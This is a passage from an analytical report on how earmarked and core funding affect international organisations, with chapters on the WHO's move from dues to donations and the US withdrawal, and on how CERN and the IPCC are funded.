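*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) is the largest comparison of individual projects. It covers 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The researchers expected earmarked projects to perform worse because fundraising and reporting take up time that staff could spend on the projects.

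Most of the data came from the World Bank, whose evaluators rate the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. After adjusting for country, sector, year, project size and whether the project was a pilot, the researchers found that earmarked projects scored 0.07 points lower, a very small difference but probably not due to chance.

The gap might exist because donors choose different projects, such as political favourites that would have gone badly under any funding. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a project has earmarked money but should not otherwise affect its rating. The Bank uses 17 types of loan, and donors favour some over others. The researchers predicted earmarking from the share of earmarked projects within each loan type and year, and adjusted for how well the Bank usually performed with that type of loan. This raised the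 estimated gap to 0.47 points. The researchers acknowledge that such a large jump could make readers doubt the method.

They also found that earmarked projects cost the Bank about 1.5 times as much to supervise. The instrumental-variable estimate is hard to believe here, because it implies that earmarking multiplies supervision costs by more than 20, and its margin of error includes no effect. The ordinary comparison is more believable, but it can't rule out that donors pick projects that need more supervision anyway.

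A summary in the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *What is at stake* (2026) wrongly applies the figure of 1.5 to the cost of the whole project instead of the cost of supervision. If a $100 million project needs $1 million of supervision, the extra cost is $500,000, or half a per cent of the project's cost. The summary also reports a review of the wider research by German and Swedish evaluators, and concludes that core-funded projects consistently do better. Heinzel and colleagues studied five organisations and found a statistically clear difference only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At IFAD the earmarked projects scored slightly higher, though this could be chance. Even at the World Bank, they did not find the effect when they looked at whether projects achieved their goals.

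Reinsberg and Siauwijaya compared whole organisations, using 64 assessments of 32 bodies by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of mostly donor governments. Their main analysis covered the 46 assessments with enough data. They separated process performance, which covers planning, management and learning, from outcome performance, which covers results. A body with an earmarked share 30 percentage points higher scored 0.4 points lower on process (plausible range 0.13 to 0.66), or more than a third of a standard deviation.

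They also tried an instrumental variable based on how much a body competes for donors with others doing similar work. The result was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant once they included all their controls. They found no link between earmarking and outcomes. The International Organization for Migration, which depends almost entirely on voluntary money, was among the worst on process and among the best on outcomes.

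The same pattern would appear if donors imposed earmarks on bodies that were already badly run. There is some evidence against this explanation. In research accompanying the Earmarked Funding Dataset, bodies with good outcome ratings went on to receive more earmarked money, while their core funding did not change. This only partly addresses the concern, because those ratings cover outcomes, while the link that Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found was with process.

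The Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* reports second-hand that the UNDP's core funding is associated with measurable gains in the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, but its earmarked funding is not. Many other things affect a country's score, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the money was managed.

Donor requirements create a clear administrative burden. In 2016 the WHO prepared 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors, or about eight a day. Some donors also want to do their own checks. *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (Miranda Hita, 2025), from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, examines requests that go beyond the assurances UN bodies normally give. *Pathologies in the United Nations Development System* (Baumann and Reinsberg, 2025) links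 earmarked funding with duplicated work and poor coordination between agencies.

Staff do not necessarily object to earmarking. PoliSciData's *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work* summarises an experiment with employees of six UN organisations, in which researchers randomly varied the kind of earmarking they described and asked how desirable it was. Staff preferred earmarks that supported their own area of work. The kind of earmark did not change how much funding they thought their organisation should have, or what overheads they expected it to charge. An organisation may therefore want more core money while many of its departments are content with their earmarks.

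These studies suggest that earmarking makes organisations somewhat harder and more expensive to run. Like Lall's work, they measured performance and not willingness to criticise a donor, so they cannot show whether earmarking makes organisations less candid.

### Setting standards and judging states

Daugirdas argues that earmarks are especially troubling when they fund setting standards or judging how states behave. A donor that chooses which district gets a vaccination campaign may distort a body's priorities, but the vaccine works just as well. A safety standard can lose its authority if people merely suspect that a donor influenced it.

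Daugirdas is particularly worried that officials rely on unwritten practices. WHO officials who run standard-setting projects try not to depend on a single donor, but they decide this case by case. The WHO publishes its donors' names and the amounts they give, but not the conditions attached, so outsiders can't check how often officials succeed. She expects exceptions to multiply until staff no longer notice them. Short contracts make this more likely, because temporary employees have less time to learn unwritten rules and less reason to defend the organisation. A report from the early 2010s found that about 45 per cent of the UN system's personnel did not have regular staff contracts.

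Her argument covers two donor powers. A donor can stop any voluntary gift, earmarked or not, and Saudi Arabia used that power against Ban Ki-moon in 2016. An earmark also lets the donor reward or punish a single activity. A government that dislikes an inspection report can end its grant for inspections and keep paying for a vaccination programme that is popular at home. If it gives core money, it has to cut support for both or neither, so earmarks make it easier to punish a particular finding.

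The UN human rights office is the main case against her argument, because it shows that earmarks don't have to silence a body. Most of the voluntary money it relies on is earmarked, yet it often criticizes governments. In 2018 it condemned the immigration policy of the United States, one of its donors, and the US ambassador publicly attacked it in response.

They may still affect which countries the office monitors. In 2019 it spent about 60 per cent of its voluntary money on fieldwork. Its staff in Geneva could denounce a donor even if the office had no money to monitor a country that its donors would rather ignore. Its annual reports do not give the conditions on individual gifts, so an outsider can't tell whether this happens.

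The number of donors may matter more than the earmarks themselves. Daugirdas says concern should grow as the number of donors falls, and gives the example of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which has two dominant donors. But that office, unlike the human rights office, does not exist mainly to criticise governments, so comparing the two offices can't isolate the effect of money.

The evidence on standards is even thinner. Daugirdas's concern is reasonable, but for now it rests mainly on incentives. A good test would compare standards funded by gifts from governments whose own industries had a lot at stake with similar standards funded by dues. If the first group were more lenient, that would strongly support her concern. Researchers can't run this test unless organisations disclose the terms of the gifts.

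### The case for earmarks

Without earmarks, international bodies might have had less money overall. Heinzel and colleagues show that core funding for development organisations stayed roughly level between 1990 and 2020, while earmarked funding grew from almost nothing to about half of the total. They conclude that earmarked money mostly came on top of core funding. But nobody knows whether core funding would have grown if donors had been unable to earmark, and the researchers leave that question open. Graham thinks donors did come to use earmarks as a substitute for core funding.

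Earmarks also help governments account for their spending. A minister can't show a parliament or an auditor what a core contribution bought, because it goes into the general budget. An earmark lets the minister point to a particular project, and it can win over legislators who would not support the organisation as a whole. Senator Mitch McConnell's support for the WHO's polio work, for example, goes back to his childhood experience of the disease. But Devex's *How dependent are multilaterals on earmarked funding* describes a 2013 survey in which donors said they earmarked mainly to shape an organisation's agenda and to make their contributions more visible.

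The best argument for earmarks at scientific and oversight bodies is that they can pay for work that most members would not fund. Many governments are reluctant to pay for scrutiny of governments, but a few willing states can keep such work going even if they would lose a vote on its budget. In 2016, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights relied on voluntary contributions to get through a severe financial crisis.

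The same freedom can take an organisation away from what its members want. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes donor governments, including politically mainstream ones, that increasingly use earmarked money to curb migration. It notes that most member states do not yet support refocusing international organisations entirely on a far-right migration agenda. Supporters of human rights monitoring also use earmarks, so a rule against all earmarks would stop both. A more useful rule would depend on whether the members have already given the body the task and whether the donor has a stake in the findings.

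### Attempts to loosen the earmarks

In April 2019 the UN and its donors agreed a Funding Compact. The donors promised more flexible money and a higher share of core funding, and the agencies promised to become more open and efficient. By 2024 the core share of voluntary funding had fallen, according to Graham. UN agencies complain that they carried out their reforms but donors did not keep their promises.

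The Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement on humanitarian aid, asked donors to give at least 30 per cent of their money with loose earmarks or none. It had more than 70 signatories by 2025, but the effort stalled, according to the Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance*. The UN Environment Programme suggested how much each country should contribute voluntarily. This brought in more donors and more unearmarked money at first, but has worked less well in recent years.

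Donors have a reason to break such promises. A government gets the credit for its own earmarked project, but it shares the benefits of core funding with every other member. It therefore does best when the others give core funding and it earmarks its own. Sweden and Belgium have adopted policies to limit their earmarking anyway, so governments can overcome this incentive.

The cuts of 2025 and 2026 have made it harder for agencies to insist on better terms. MOPAN found agencies trying to protect their work partly by staying aligned with donors' priorities. One agency told MOPAN that it had laid off more than 30 per cent of its staff after losing project money, because the overheads on those projects had helped pay for its core work. Agencies in this position will find it hard to turn down earmarked funding.

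Pooled funds are a compromise that gives agencies more freedom than tight earmarks. Dafano, in *IO Autonomy and ‘Minilateral Aid’*, argues that pooled funding is the best kind of voluntary funding for member states, but notes that there is no systematic evidence yet on its effects. A pooled fund should protect a body well against one angry donor, but less well if the contributors share an interest. If the largest producers of a chemical jointly funded the body that set its safety standard, pooling their money would do little to reassure anyone.

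The UN also charges a coordination levy of 1 per cent on tightly earmarked gifts for development work. The money helps pay for the officials who coordinate the UN's agencies in each country. On a $10 million gift the levy is $100,000, which is unlikely to dissuade a donor from earmarking. It also gives the UN's coordinators a small financial interest in tight earmarking, since they would lose this income if donors stopped.

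Daugirdas would regulate the gifts themselves. Organisations could publish a list of conditions they will not accept, but she thinks they first need to disclose their existing practices, because outsiders know too little to write good rules. A body could also reserve its core money for standards and judging states, and leave donors to pay for other projects. In the 190-member example, even the lower dues of $20 million would cover all the inspections, but no dues would be left for anything else. Any large member could then put the inspections at risk by withholding its payments.

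Stricter rules on earmarks might also lead donors to seek influence in other ways. In *Earmarking, Staffing and Control of International Organizations*, Thorvaldsdottir compared wealthy countries' funding with the nationality of staff at UN agencies. Donors with more nationals on an agency's staff earmarked their contributions less strictly. She suggests that donors who can influence an organisation through its staff have less need to do so through their money.

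Another possible explanation is that a government that trusts an organisation encourages its citizens to work there and also gives more freely. Thorvaldsdottir found the same pattern for staff who do not work on policy, which fits this explanation fairly well, since they have fewer chances to steer decisions. But governments do use staff as well as money to gain influence. *Siloes of influence* (Reinsberg and Heinzel, 2026) lists national staffing programmes and earmarks among the ways states divide international organisations into separate areas of influence. If an organisation banned earmarks but let donors choose and pay some of its staff, the same governments could still influence the same work.

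## The World Health Organization's move from dues to donations, and its attempt to reverse it

Like the UN development system, the WHO moved from dues to donations, and its members have voted to reverse the change. When governments founded the agency in 1948, dues paid for all of its work. By 2017 they covered only 20 per cent of its base budget, as its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states in a speech that Premium Times reported in May 2026. By May 2026 the members had agreed to raise dues to half of that budget, and the United States, the largest payer, had left.

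### Frozen dues and the quarrel over medicines

In 1955 the WHO opened a special account for voluntary donations to malaria eradication, and the United States supplied most of the money. Dues still provided three-quarters of the WHO's revenue in the 1970s. The World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, then restricted the budget that dues paid for. In the early 1980s it allowed increases only for inflation, and in 1993 it stopped even those, as Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer explain in *Flexibly funding WHO?* (2023). Voluntary money had overtaken dues by the early 1990s.

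The WHO kept growing despite the freezes. Governments that had voted to hold dues down could still pay for projects they liked, so the freezes limited only the money that members controlled together.

During the first freeze, in 1985, the United States withheld its contribution to the WHO's regular budget, partly in protest against a programme on essential medicines, according to the historians Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee. In 1977 the WHO had published a model list of about 200 essential medicines, mostly cheap drugs no longer under patent, to help poorer countries decide what to buy first. The programme, which began in 1981, helped governments put the list into practice. Many pharmaceutical companies objected because a short list of generic drugs threatened their sales of branded ones. Congress was also demanding more control over UN budgets in general in 1985, so the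 medicines dispute was only part of the reason for the non-payment.

The programme survived, and the WHO still revises the list every two years. Much of the programme's money came from voluntary gifts by northern European governments, which protected the work by continuing to give, though they could have stopped at any time. The United States had used its dues to put pressure on the WHO, even though dues are supposedly safer than donations.

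American pressure may still have had some effect. Health campaigners wanted an international code on how companies market medicines, like the one on baby formula that the Assembly had adopted in 1981 with only the United States voting against. In 1988 the Assembly instead endorsed non-binding ethical criteria for promoting medicines. But other governments also had drug industries to protect, so the members might have chosen non-binding criteria even without any threat to the budget.

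### Which budget a percentage refers to

Published figures for the share of dues in the WHO's funding range from 12 to 22 per cent for almost the same years, because they refer to different budgets. The base budget pays for the WHO's regular health programmes and for its headquarters, regional and country offices. The total programme budget also includes emergency operations, polio eradication and some special research programmes. The WHO may then receive more than the Assembly approved, since donors respond to events. Dues were about $957 million for each two-year period in the early 2020s, which gives three different shares:

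| Dues of about $957 million compared with | Size of the budget | Share from dues |
|---|---|---|
| Base budget, 2022–23 | $4.4 billion | 22% |
| Total budget as approved, 2020–21 | $5.8 billion | 16% |
| Total budget as finally funded, 2020–21 | $8.0 billion | 12% |

Tedros's figure of a fifth refers to the base budget, whereas the WHO states on its website that dues cover less than 20 per cent of the total budget. A large emergency appeal can lower the share of dues in the total budget without changing the base budget. By March 2025, for example, the WHO had allocated $2.76 billion to emergency operations for 2024–25.

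### Who gives, and for what

Iwunna and colleagues built a dataset of the WHO's income from its audited accounts and annual donor lists. They found that voluntary contributions rose from 75 per cent of the final programme budget in 2010–11 to 88 per cent in 2020–21. The pandemic exaggerated the change, because donors gave about $2.2 billion more in 2020–21 than the approved budget required. None of the extra money went to the base budget.

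The dataset provides better evidence about earmarks, which hardly loosened over the decade. Tightly earmarked gifts fell only from 91 to 89 per cent of voluntary money. The WHO persuaded some donors to fund broad themes, such as universal health coverage, and this money grew from $14 million to $480 million. Voluntary money with no earmark rose only from $235 million to $285 million, and at one point it fell to $148 million. In 2021 alone, the WHO signed 1,300 funding agreements.

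High-income countries, and donors based in them, provided 90 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2020. Pharmaceutical companies and their foundations provided less than 2 per cent, but the $51.8 million they gave in 2016 was more than the combined voluntary contributions of member states in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

The Gates Foundation is by far the WHO's largest private donor. It gave $752 million in earmarked money in 2020–21, equal to 13 per cent of the approved total budget. Iwunna and colleagues count only direct gifts, so they miss foundation money that reaches the WHO through Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines.

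In 2025 researchers at Queen Mary University of London, where Kennedy and Harmer work, published a closer study of the foundation's grants. They searched the foundation's list of more than 36,000 grants and found 640 to the WHO, worth $5.5 billion, between 2000 and 2024. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that $3.2 billion of this was for polio. The foundation provided 56.5 per cent of the WHO's polio funding in 2022 and 2023. It also gave $297 million for mosquito-borne diseases, mainly malaria, and $52 million for work on smoking. Less than 1 per cent of the grant money went to strengthening health systems.

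The researchers argue that such gifts draw the WHO towards vaccines and infectious diseases, although non-communicable diseases cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. But a disease's share of deaths is an imperfect guide to how much the WHO should spend on it. Eradicating a virus requires vaccination and surveillance in many countries at once, while advice on tobacco taxes may save many lives at little cost to the WHO. The Assembly also adopted the polio goal in 1988, before the foundation existed.

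Even so, the members can't easily change a programme when one private donor pays for more than half of it. In 2017 they noted "with great concern" that the WHO relied on polio money, which would shrink as the eradication campaign wound down. The foundation told CIDRAP that governments should be the WHO's main funders and that it hoped its own share would fall. The WHO replied that work on one disease can also strengthen health systems more widely. The study does not test that claim or examine whether the foundation's money has changed any of the WHO's technical advice.

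### Pockets of poverty

WHO officials call the programmes that donors leave short of money "pockets of poverty". According to the Queen Mary researchers, a programme runs short when none of the large donors wants to fund it and the WHO has already committed its dues elsewhere.

A high overall funding rate can hide severe shortages. If a base budget of $4.2 billion is 95 per cent funded, $210 million is missing. If the gap is spread evenly, every programme loses 5 per cent of its budget. If it falls entirely on three programmes that cost $140 million each, they lose half of their money.

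In February 2026 Tedros named emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance and climate resilience as underfunded priorities, according to UN News (2026). Donors can rarely show voters that their money prevented an epidemic, which may be one reason preparedness is underfunded. A WHO regional official told the Assembly that the WHO's emergencies programme was $553 million short in 2024–25, according to Health Policy Watch's *Grim warning of dwindling funds for emergencies*. The WHO's contingency fund, which allows it to respond to an outbreak before donors do, began 2026 with only $19.5 million.

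### Money or deference: Ebola and Covid-19

The WHO had created the contingency fund after its slow response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The response was slow partly because the WHO was short of money. It had lost hundreds of headquarters posts after the financial crisis, and its 2014–15 budget cut funding for outbreak and crisis response by about half. Margaret Chan, then its head, complained that money came in during an emergency and stopped afterwards, so the WHO had to let the staff go. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, recommended in 2015 that members raise dues by 5 per cent, but in 2017 they agreed to only 3 per cent.

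The WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak. Lack of money does not explain the delay, since a declaration costs almost nothing. Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior officials discussed a declaration in June 2014 and worried that it might anger the affected African countries and damage their economies. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone paid too little in dues to threaten the WHO's budget, but they could make it difficult for its staff to work there.

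The WHO's caution towards China in early 2020 is even harder to explain by money. In January, Tedros publicly praised China's openness about the new coronavirus. In the same weeks, WHO officials were complaining privately that China was sharing too little information, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. In 2018–19 the United States had given the WHO about $890 million, some ten times as much as China. If the WHO simply followed its largest funder, it should have been more willing to criticise China. China did announce gifts to the WHO of $20 million in March and $30 million in April, but these came after the praise.

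The WHO needed information and access from China. It can't send investigators to a country that refuses them, and in January 2020 no other state could supply the early patient data. Resource dependence theory fits this case well if the scarce resource is access. WHO officials may also have judged that public praise would get them more data than criticism would, which would make the praise a tactic and not only a sign of weakness.

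The WHO already got most of its money from donors when Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticized China during the 2003 SARS outbreak, which suggests that funding was not decisive. But she was about to leave office and China was less powerful then, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

The United States later gave the WHO's lack of independence as a reason for leaving. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the US health department (HHS), refers to inappropriate political influence by member states. Higher dues would do little about that complaint. The WHO could employ more epidemic specialists between emergencies, but they would still need a government's permission to enter its country. The member states also elect the director-general, so candidates need the votes of governments that pay very little.

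### Why donors keep their earmarks

Activist groups such as the People's Health Movement have long argued that rich countries kept dues low and then used donations to steer the WHO. Members did freeze dues while some increased their donations, but a finance ministry may support a freeze simply to save money. Campaigners also worry about the WHO Foundation, a legally separate charity that raises money from companies and individuals for global health. Such a charity can comply with the WHO's ban on using company money to set standards and still make the agency more dependent on corporate goodwill.

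Not all of donors' reasons for earmarking involve control. Iwunna and colleagues cite interviews in which 20 current and former WHO staff described donors as wanting concrete, measurable results that count as development aid under international rules. Poorer countries earmark too, and many direct their gifts to outbreak response, which is likely to benefit them.

The dataset also shows that lower-middle-income countries provided 6 per cent of member states' voluntary contributions in 2020, while upper-middle-income countries provided only 3 per cent, although their combined economies are about three times as large. Iwunna and colleagues suggest that the richer group would have to give much more to gain any influence, so it has little reason to increase its contributions. They conclude that the WHO should find out why donors prefer earmarks before relying on higher dues to solve the problem.

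### The vote to raise dues

In May 2022 the Assembly agreed to raise dues to half of the 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. A panel on pandemic preparedness had recommended two-thirds of the base budget, and the WHO's own oversight committee had suggested that dues might pay for all of it. The agreed increase would raise dues from $957 million to $2.18 billion for each two-year period. If the base budget grew after 2022–23, dues would cover less than half of it.

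The members have so far raised dues twice, by 20 per cent for the 2024–25 budget and by another 20 per cent for 2026–27, according to a WHO (2025) news release. Because the second increase builds on the first, dues for 2026–27 are 44 per cent above their 2022–23 level and will total about $1.38 billion if every member pays.

Governments may pay the higher dues with money they would otherwise have donated. The WHO would then have no more money in total, but its members would jointly decide how to spend more of it. Tedros made this argument to the Executive Board in February 2026. He said he did not want independence from member states but did want "a WHO that's no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

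### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The country completed its exit on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice, without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) puts the debt at about $260 million, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives $278 million.

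When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the country gave notice and met its obligations for the current financial year. The WHO maintains that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays what it owes. The State Department disputes that the law requires payment first, and one of its spokespeople said that Americans had "paid more than enough", according to RNZ (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* adds that the condition might also cover some or all of the 2026 dues. The WHO can do little to enforce payment, because its usual penalty for large debts is to take away a member's vote, which has no effect on a country that has left.

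The dispute concerns only dues, but the WHO also lost voluntary money. For 2024–25 the United States had promised $154 million to the base budget and $235 million for emergencies, according to Health Policy Watch's *African nations ask WHO for increased funding*. Other donors were also cutting back. The WHO had planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. Its Executive Board first proposed reducing this to $4.9 billion, as VOV World reported, and in May 2025 the Assembly approved $4.2 billion. The WHO's news release describes the $5.3 billion as approved, but the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) calls it a proposal. Official documents put the cut at 21 or 22 per cent, but measured against the previous base budget of just under $5 billion, it was about 15 per cent.

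The staff cuts were deeper. By 13 March 2026, 2,507 people had left, including 1,232 whose posts the WHO had abolished, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts*. Most of the others retired, left voluntarily or had short contracts that were not renewed. Health Policy Watch's *WHO cutting up to 28% of staff by June 2026* reports a projected net loss of 2,371 positions by mid-2026, about a quarter of the 9,401 staff at the start of 2025. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly recap* reports a fall of only about 10 per cent, to 8,569, but that figure is for 2025, before many of the departures.

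These cuts fell most heavily on headquarters, at 16 per cent, which matters for the WHO's scientific work because much of its work on standards takes place there. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that wants the WHO to concentrate on worldwide tasks such as health security, criticised the WHO for this, but could not tell whether management had chosen badly or member states had insisted on protecting their own regions. The WHO also moved some disease surveillance to Germany and some work on health staffing to its academy in France. This may save money, but could make the work more dependent on the host governments.

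### Did the higher dues soften the shock?

In February 2026 Tedros told the Executive Board that without the increases in dues "we would have been in a far worse situation than we are". By then the WHO had found about 85 per cent of the money for its 2026–27 base budget. He put the figure at 90 per cent in May and 95 per cent in October, according to Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026). A rival explanation for these high percentages is that the WHO cut its budget to fit its income.

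In 2022–23 the United States owed $219 million of the $957 million in dues, and the other members owed $738 million. If the other members' shares stayed the same, two increases of 20 per cent would raise their dues to about $1.06 billion. By this rough calculation, the reform brings in an extra $325 million or so over two years, provided that they all pay.

In 2024–25 the United States should have contributed about $414 million to the WHO's base budget, including $260 million in unpaid dues and $154 million in promised gifts. The $325 million in extra dues from other members would replace more than three-quarters of that loss. Without the extra dues, the WHO would have had to find the money elsewhere or cut its budget to less than $3.9 billion.

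Tedros is right that the reform softened the shock, but spending cuts did more to balance the budget. The WHO reduced its base budget by about $0.8 billion from the previous period, or $1.1 billion from its original plan. The roughly $4 billion it had secured by October 2026 would have covered only 75 per cent of that plan.

Higher dues also can't explain why the funding rate rose after the budget vote. Health Policy Watch's *Tedros urges countries to support modest budget* reported that, in May 2025, Tedros said the WHO had secured more than $2.6 billion. That figure already assumed the second dues increase, so nearly all of the roughly $1.4 billion that followed must have been voluntary. Health Policy Watch's *Tedros* noted that some of this money was still only promised in May 2026. The WHO therefore still depended on donors to pay for the smaller budget.

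Tedros said in October that the WHO's reserves had doubled since he took office in 2017 and that its budget was 23 per cent larger. The reserves should help the organization survive late payments. The budget increase is less impressive, because American consumer prices rose by more than 23 per cent over the same years.

The American exit also undid most of the reform's effect on the funding mix. Dues of $1.06 billion would cover about 25 per cent of the 2026–27 base budget, compared with 22 per cent in 2022–23. Two large increases in dues moved the WHO only about three percentage points towards its target of 50 per cent, even though it had also cut its budget.

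### The increases still to come

Tedros has asked members to approve three more increases, in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Equal increases would each have to be about 17 per cent to reach $2.18 billion. The Assembly normally sets dues for the following two years, so an increase adopted in 2031 would apply to 2032–33, after the deadline members set in 2022. In May 2026, Tedros called sustainable financing essential for making the agency resilient to shocks like that of 2025 (WHO, 2026).

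The members will vote on the 2027 increase at the same Assembly that chooses his successor. One of the seven candidates, the Indonesian health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, wants dues to provide more than half of the budget. He told AFP that the cost would be small, and CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* puts it at tens of thousands of dollars for each country. That estimate is reasonable for the smallest payers, such as Belize, which owed $9,970 for 2022–23 and would owe about $23,000 at the target level. But the total increase for all members, measured from today's dues without the United States, would be more than $1.1 billion every two years.

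If nobody takes over the American share, full implementation of the dues increase would bring in only about $1.7 billion, or 39 per cent of the 2022–23 base budget. To cover that share, the other members would have to pay 28 per cent more in dues than planned.

China would pay much of this money. The WHO bases its dues on the UN scale, which sets China's share at 20 per cent. At the target level, China would therefore owe about $436 million every two years, even if it took on none of the American share. That is about twice what the United States owed in dues in 2022–23. China could not earmark its dues, but it could withhold them, as the United States has done.

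## Multi-year commitments and reserves at CERN and the IPCC

Higher dues would let the WHO's members decide together how to use more of its money, but would not ensure that the money arrives next year. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has usually known years ahead roughly how much it will receive. The IPCC can spend most of its gifts on whatever its members agree on, but it doesn't know how large they will be.

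Funding is predictable if a body knows well in advance how much it will get. It is flexible if the body itself decides what to spend it on. A body can have either without the other:

| Source of money | Predictable | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Dues to CERN | Yes | Yes |
| A ten-year grant for work on one disease | Yes | No |
| Gifts to the IPCC without an earmark | No | Yes |
| A one-year grant for a named project | No | No |

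A body with flexible funding that is not guaranteed beyond this year can choose its own questions, but it will hesitate to hire anyone for a five-year study. If it instead has a ten-year grant for one disease, it can hire the researchers but can't reassign them when a worse disease appears.

### How a long promise protects a body

A multi-year funding commitment can protect a laboratory from a government's passing anger, but it does little against lasting hostility. Suppose a government promises a laboratory five years of funding, and in the second year the laboratory publishes something that angers a minister. If the government keeps its promise, the minister has to wait at least three years to cut the money, and by then there may be a new minister who doesn't care. But if the government still objects when the commitment ends, the laboratory loses the money anyway.

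How well a multi-year commitment protects a laboratory depends largely on when a dispute with the donor begins. A fixed five-year commitment has two and a half years left on average, but it may have only a month. The laboratory therefore has a reason to be careful as renewal approaches, and perhaps to hold back an awkward report until the donor has signed. With a rolling commitment, which the donor extends by a year every year, the laboratory always has at least four years of funding left.

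Governments' promises also differ in strength. A binding commitment creates a debt under a treaty or contract, while a planning figure is only an estimate that a body uses to draft its budgets. Many pledges depend on a parliament that approves payments one year at a time, so a minister may sincerely promise four years of support and lose the vote in the second year. In the United States, even a favourable vote may not secure the money, since the White House moved in 2025 to cancel foreign spending that Congress had already approved.

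### Stable dues at CERN

CERN has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European, which pay dues in proportion to their national income. The dues come to more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and Germany, the largest payer, provides about a fifth. Each member has one vote in the Council, which decides how to spend the money.

Every year CERN's management presents a medium-term plan with expected income and spending for the next five years. The first year's figures become the budget, and the rest are for planning. Members are committed for less time than the plan covers. Under CERN's convention, a member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following calendar year, so it still owes between one and two years of dues. A government that gave notice at any point in 2027 would owe dues until the end of 2028.

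CERN members have sometimes wanted to pay less. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave because CERN took too much of his budget for international research. Physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. A notice period is useful in such disputes, although the chancellor reversed Austria's decision too quickly to test it.

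The planning figures have been less reliable. In 1994 the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) based on an agreed plan for members' future dues. Two years later Germany, which was paying for reunification, wanted to reduce its contribution by 8 to 9 per cent. The Council cut the whole budget, and CERN borrowed to finish the collider. The European Investment Bank lent it 300 million euros in 2002. Reliable dues make such loans possible, so CERN has less need for large reserves than the UN, which cannot borrow from banks.

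CERN's own members decided to end its cooperation with Russia, but a fixed-term agreement delayed the break by more than two years. Although Russia had never been a member and paid no dues, it supplied scientists, money and equipment for experiments. In June 2022, less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the CERN Council announced that it intended to end the cooperation when the current agreement expired on 30 November 2024. Russian institutes could stay until then. Around 500 scientists linked to them then lost their access, but CERN kept a separate agreement with an international nuclear research institute near Moscow.

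### Funding rules or harmless physics?

CERN's funding rules explain only part of its stability. The OPCW also has compulsory dues and a jointly agreed budget, yet it ran short of money in 2026. CERN's physics results do not require any government to close a power station or admit an inspector. Its members also benefit directly, since CERN buys equipment from their companies and trains their scientists. And CERN has never depended on dues from the United States, which is not a member and whose arrears have done the most damage elsewhere.

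The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas is a better test of the funding rules, because its findings would have been as harmless as CERN's. It was to be larger than CERN's LHC, and Congress voted on its funding every year. Its estimated cost more than doubled, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN's Council approved the LHC the following year, and the project survived budget cuts and cost overruns.

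The comparison is imperfect because CERN already had a tunnel, which made its collider cheaper to build. Still, it suggests that shared dues and a long-term plan help a project survive financial trouble. It doesn't show whether they would protect a finding that a member government hated, because CERN has never had to publish one.

CERN's proposed next machine, the Future Circular Collider, may depend partly on earmarked gifts. It would need a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long, and its first stage would cost around 15 billion Swiss francs. In December 2025 CERN announced private pledges of 860 million euros towards the collider, the first private pledges for one of its flagship projects. The donors were the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel.

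These pledges would cover little more than 5 per cent of the cost, and the donors have no obvious stake in the collider's results. But they offered the money before the Council had decided whether to build it, and a German official had publicly doubted in 2024 that it was affordable. The pledges make one research programme cheaper for the members than its rivals just as they have to choose. However, an official strategy group had recommended the same collider on scientific grounds that month, so the donors were backing a choice that many physicists had already made.

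### The IPCC's small fund and unpaid authors

The IPCC spends less in a year than CERN receives in three days because other people pay for most of its work. The IPCC (2026) appointed 664 experts to write its seventh assessment report, and they volunteer their time. If each gave only 200 hours in a year, their work would equal that of nearly 80 full-time staff. The IPCC's trust fund pays mostly for people from developing countries to attend meetings.

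Governments also pay for the technical support units, whose staff organise the authors' work and the reviews of their drafts. A budget paper from the IPCC (2025) lists twelve countries that support these units, including China, France, Germany, Malaysia and the United States. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, also provide support, including two senior posts in the secretariat.

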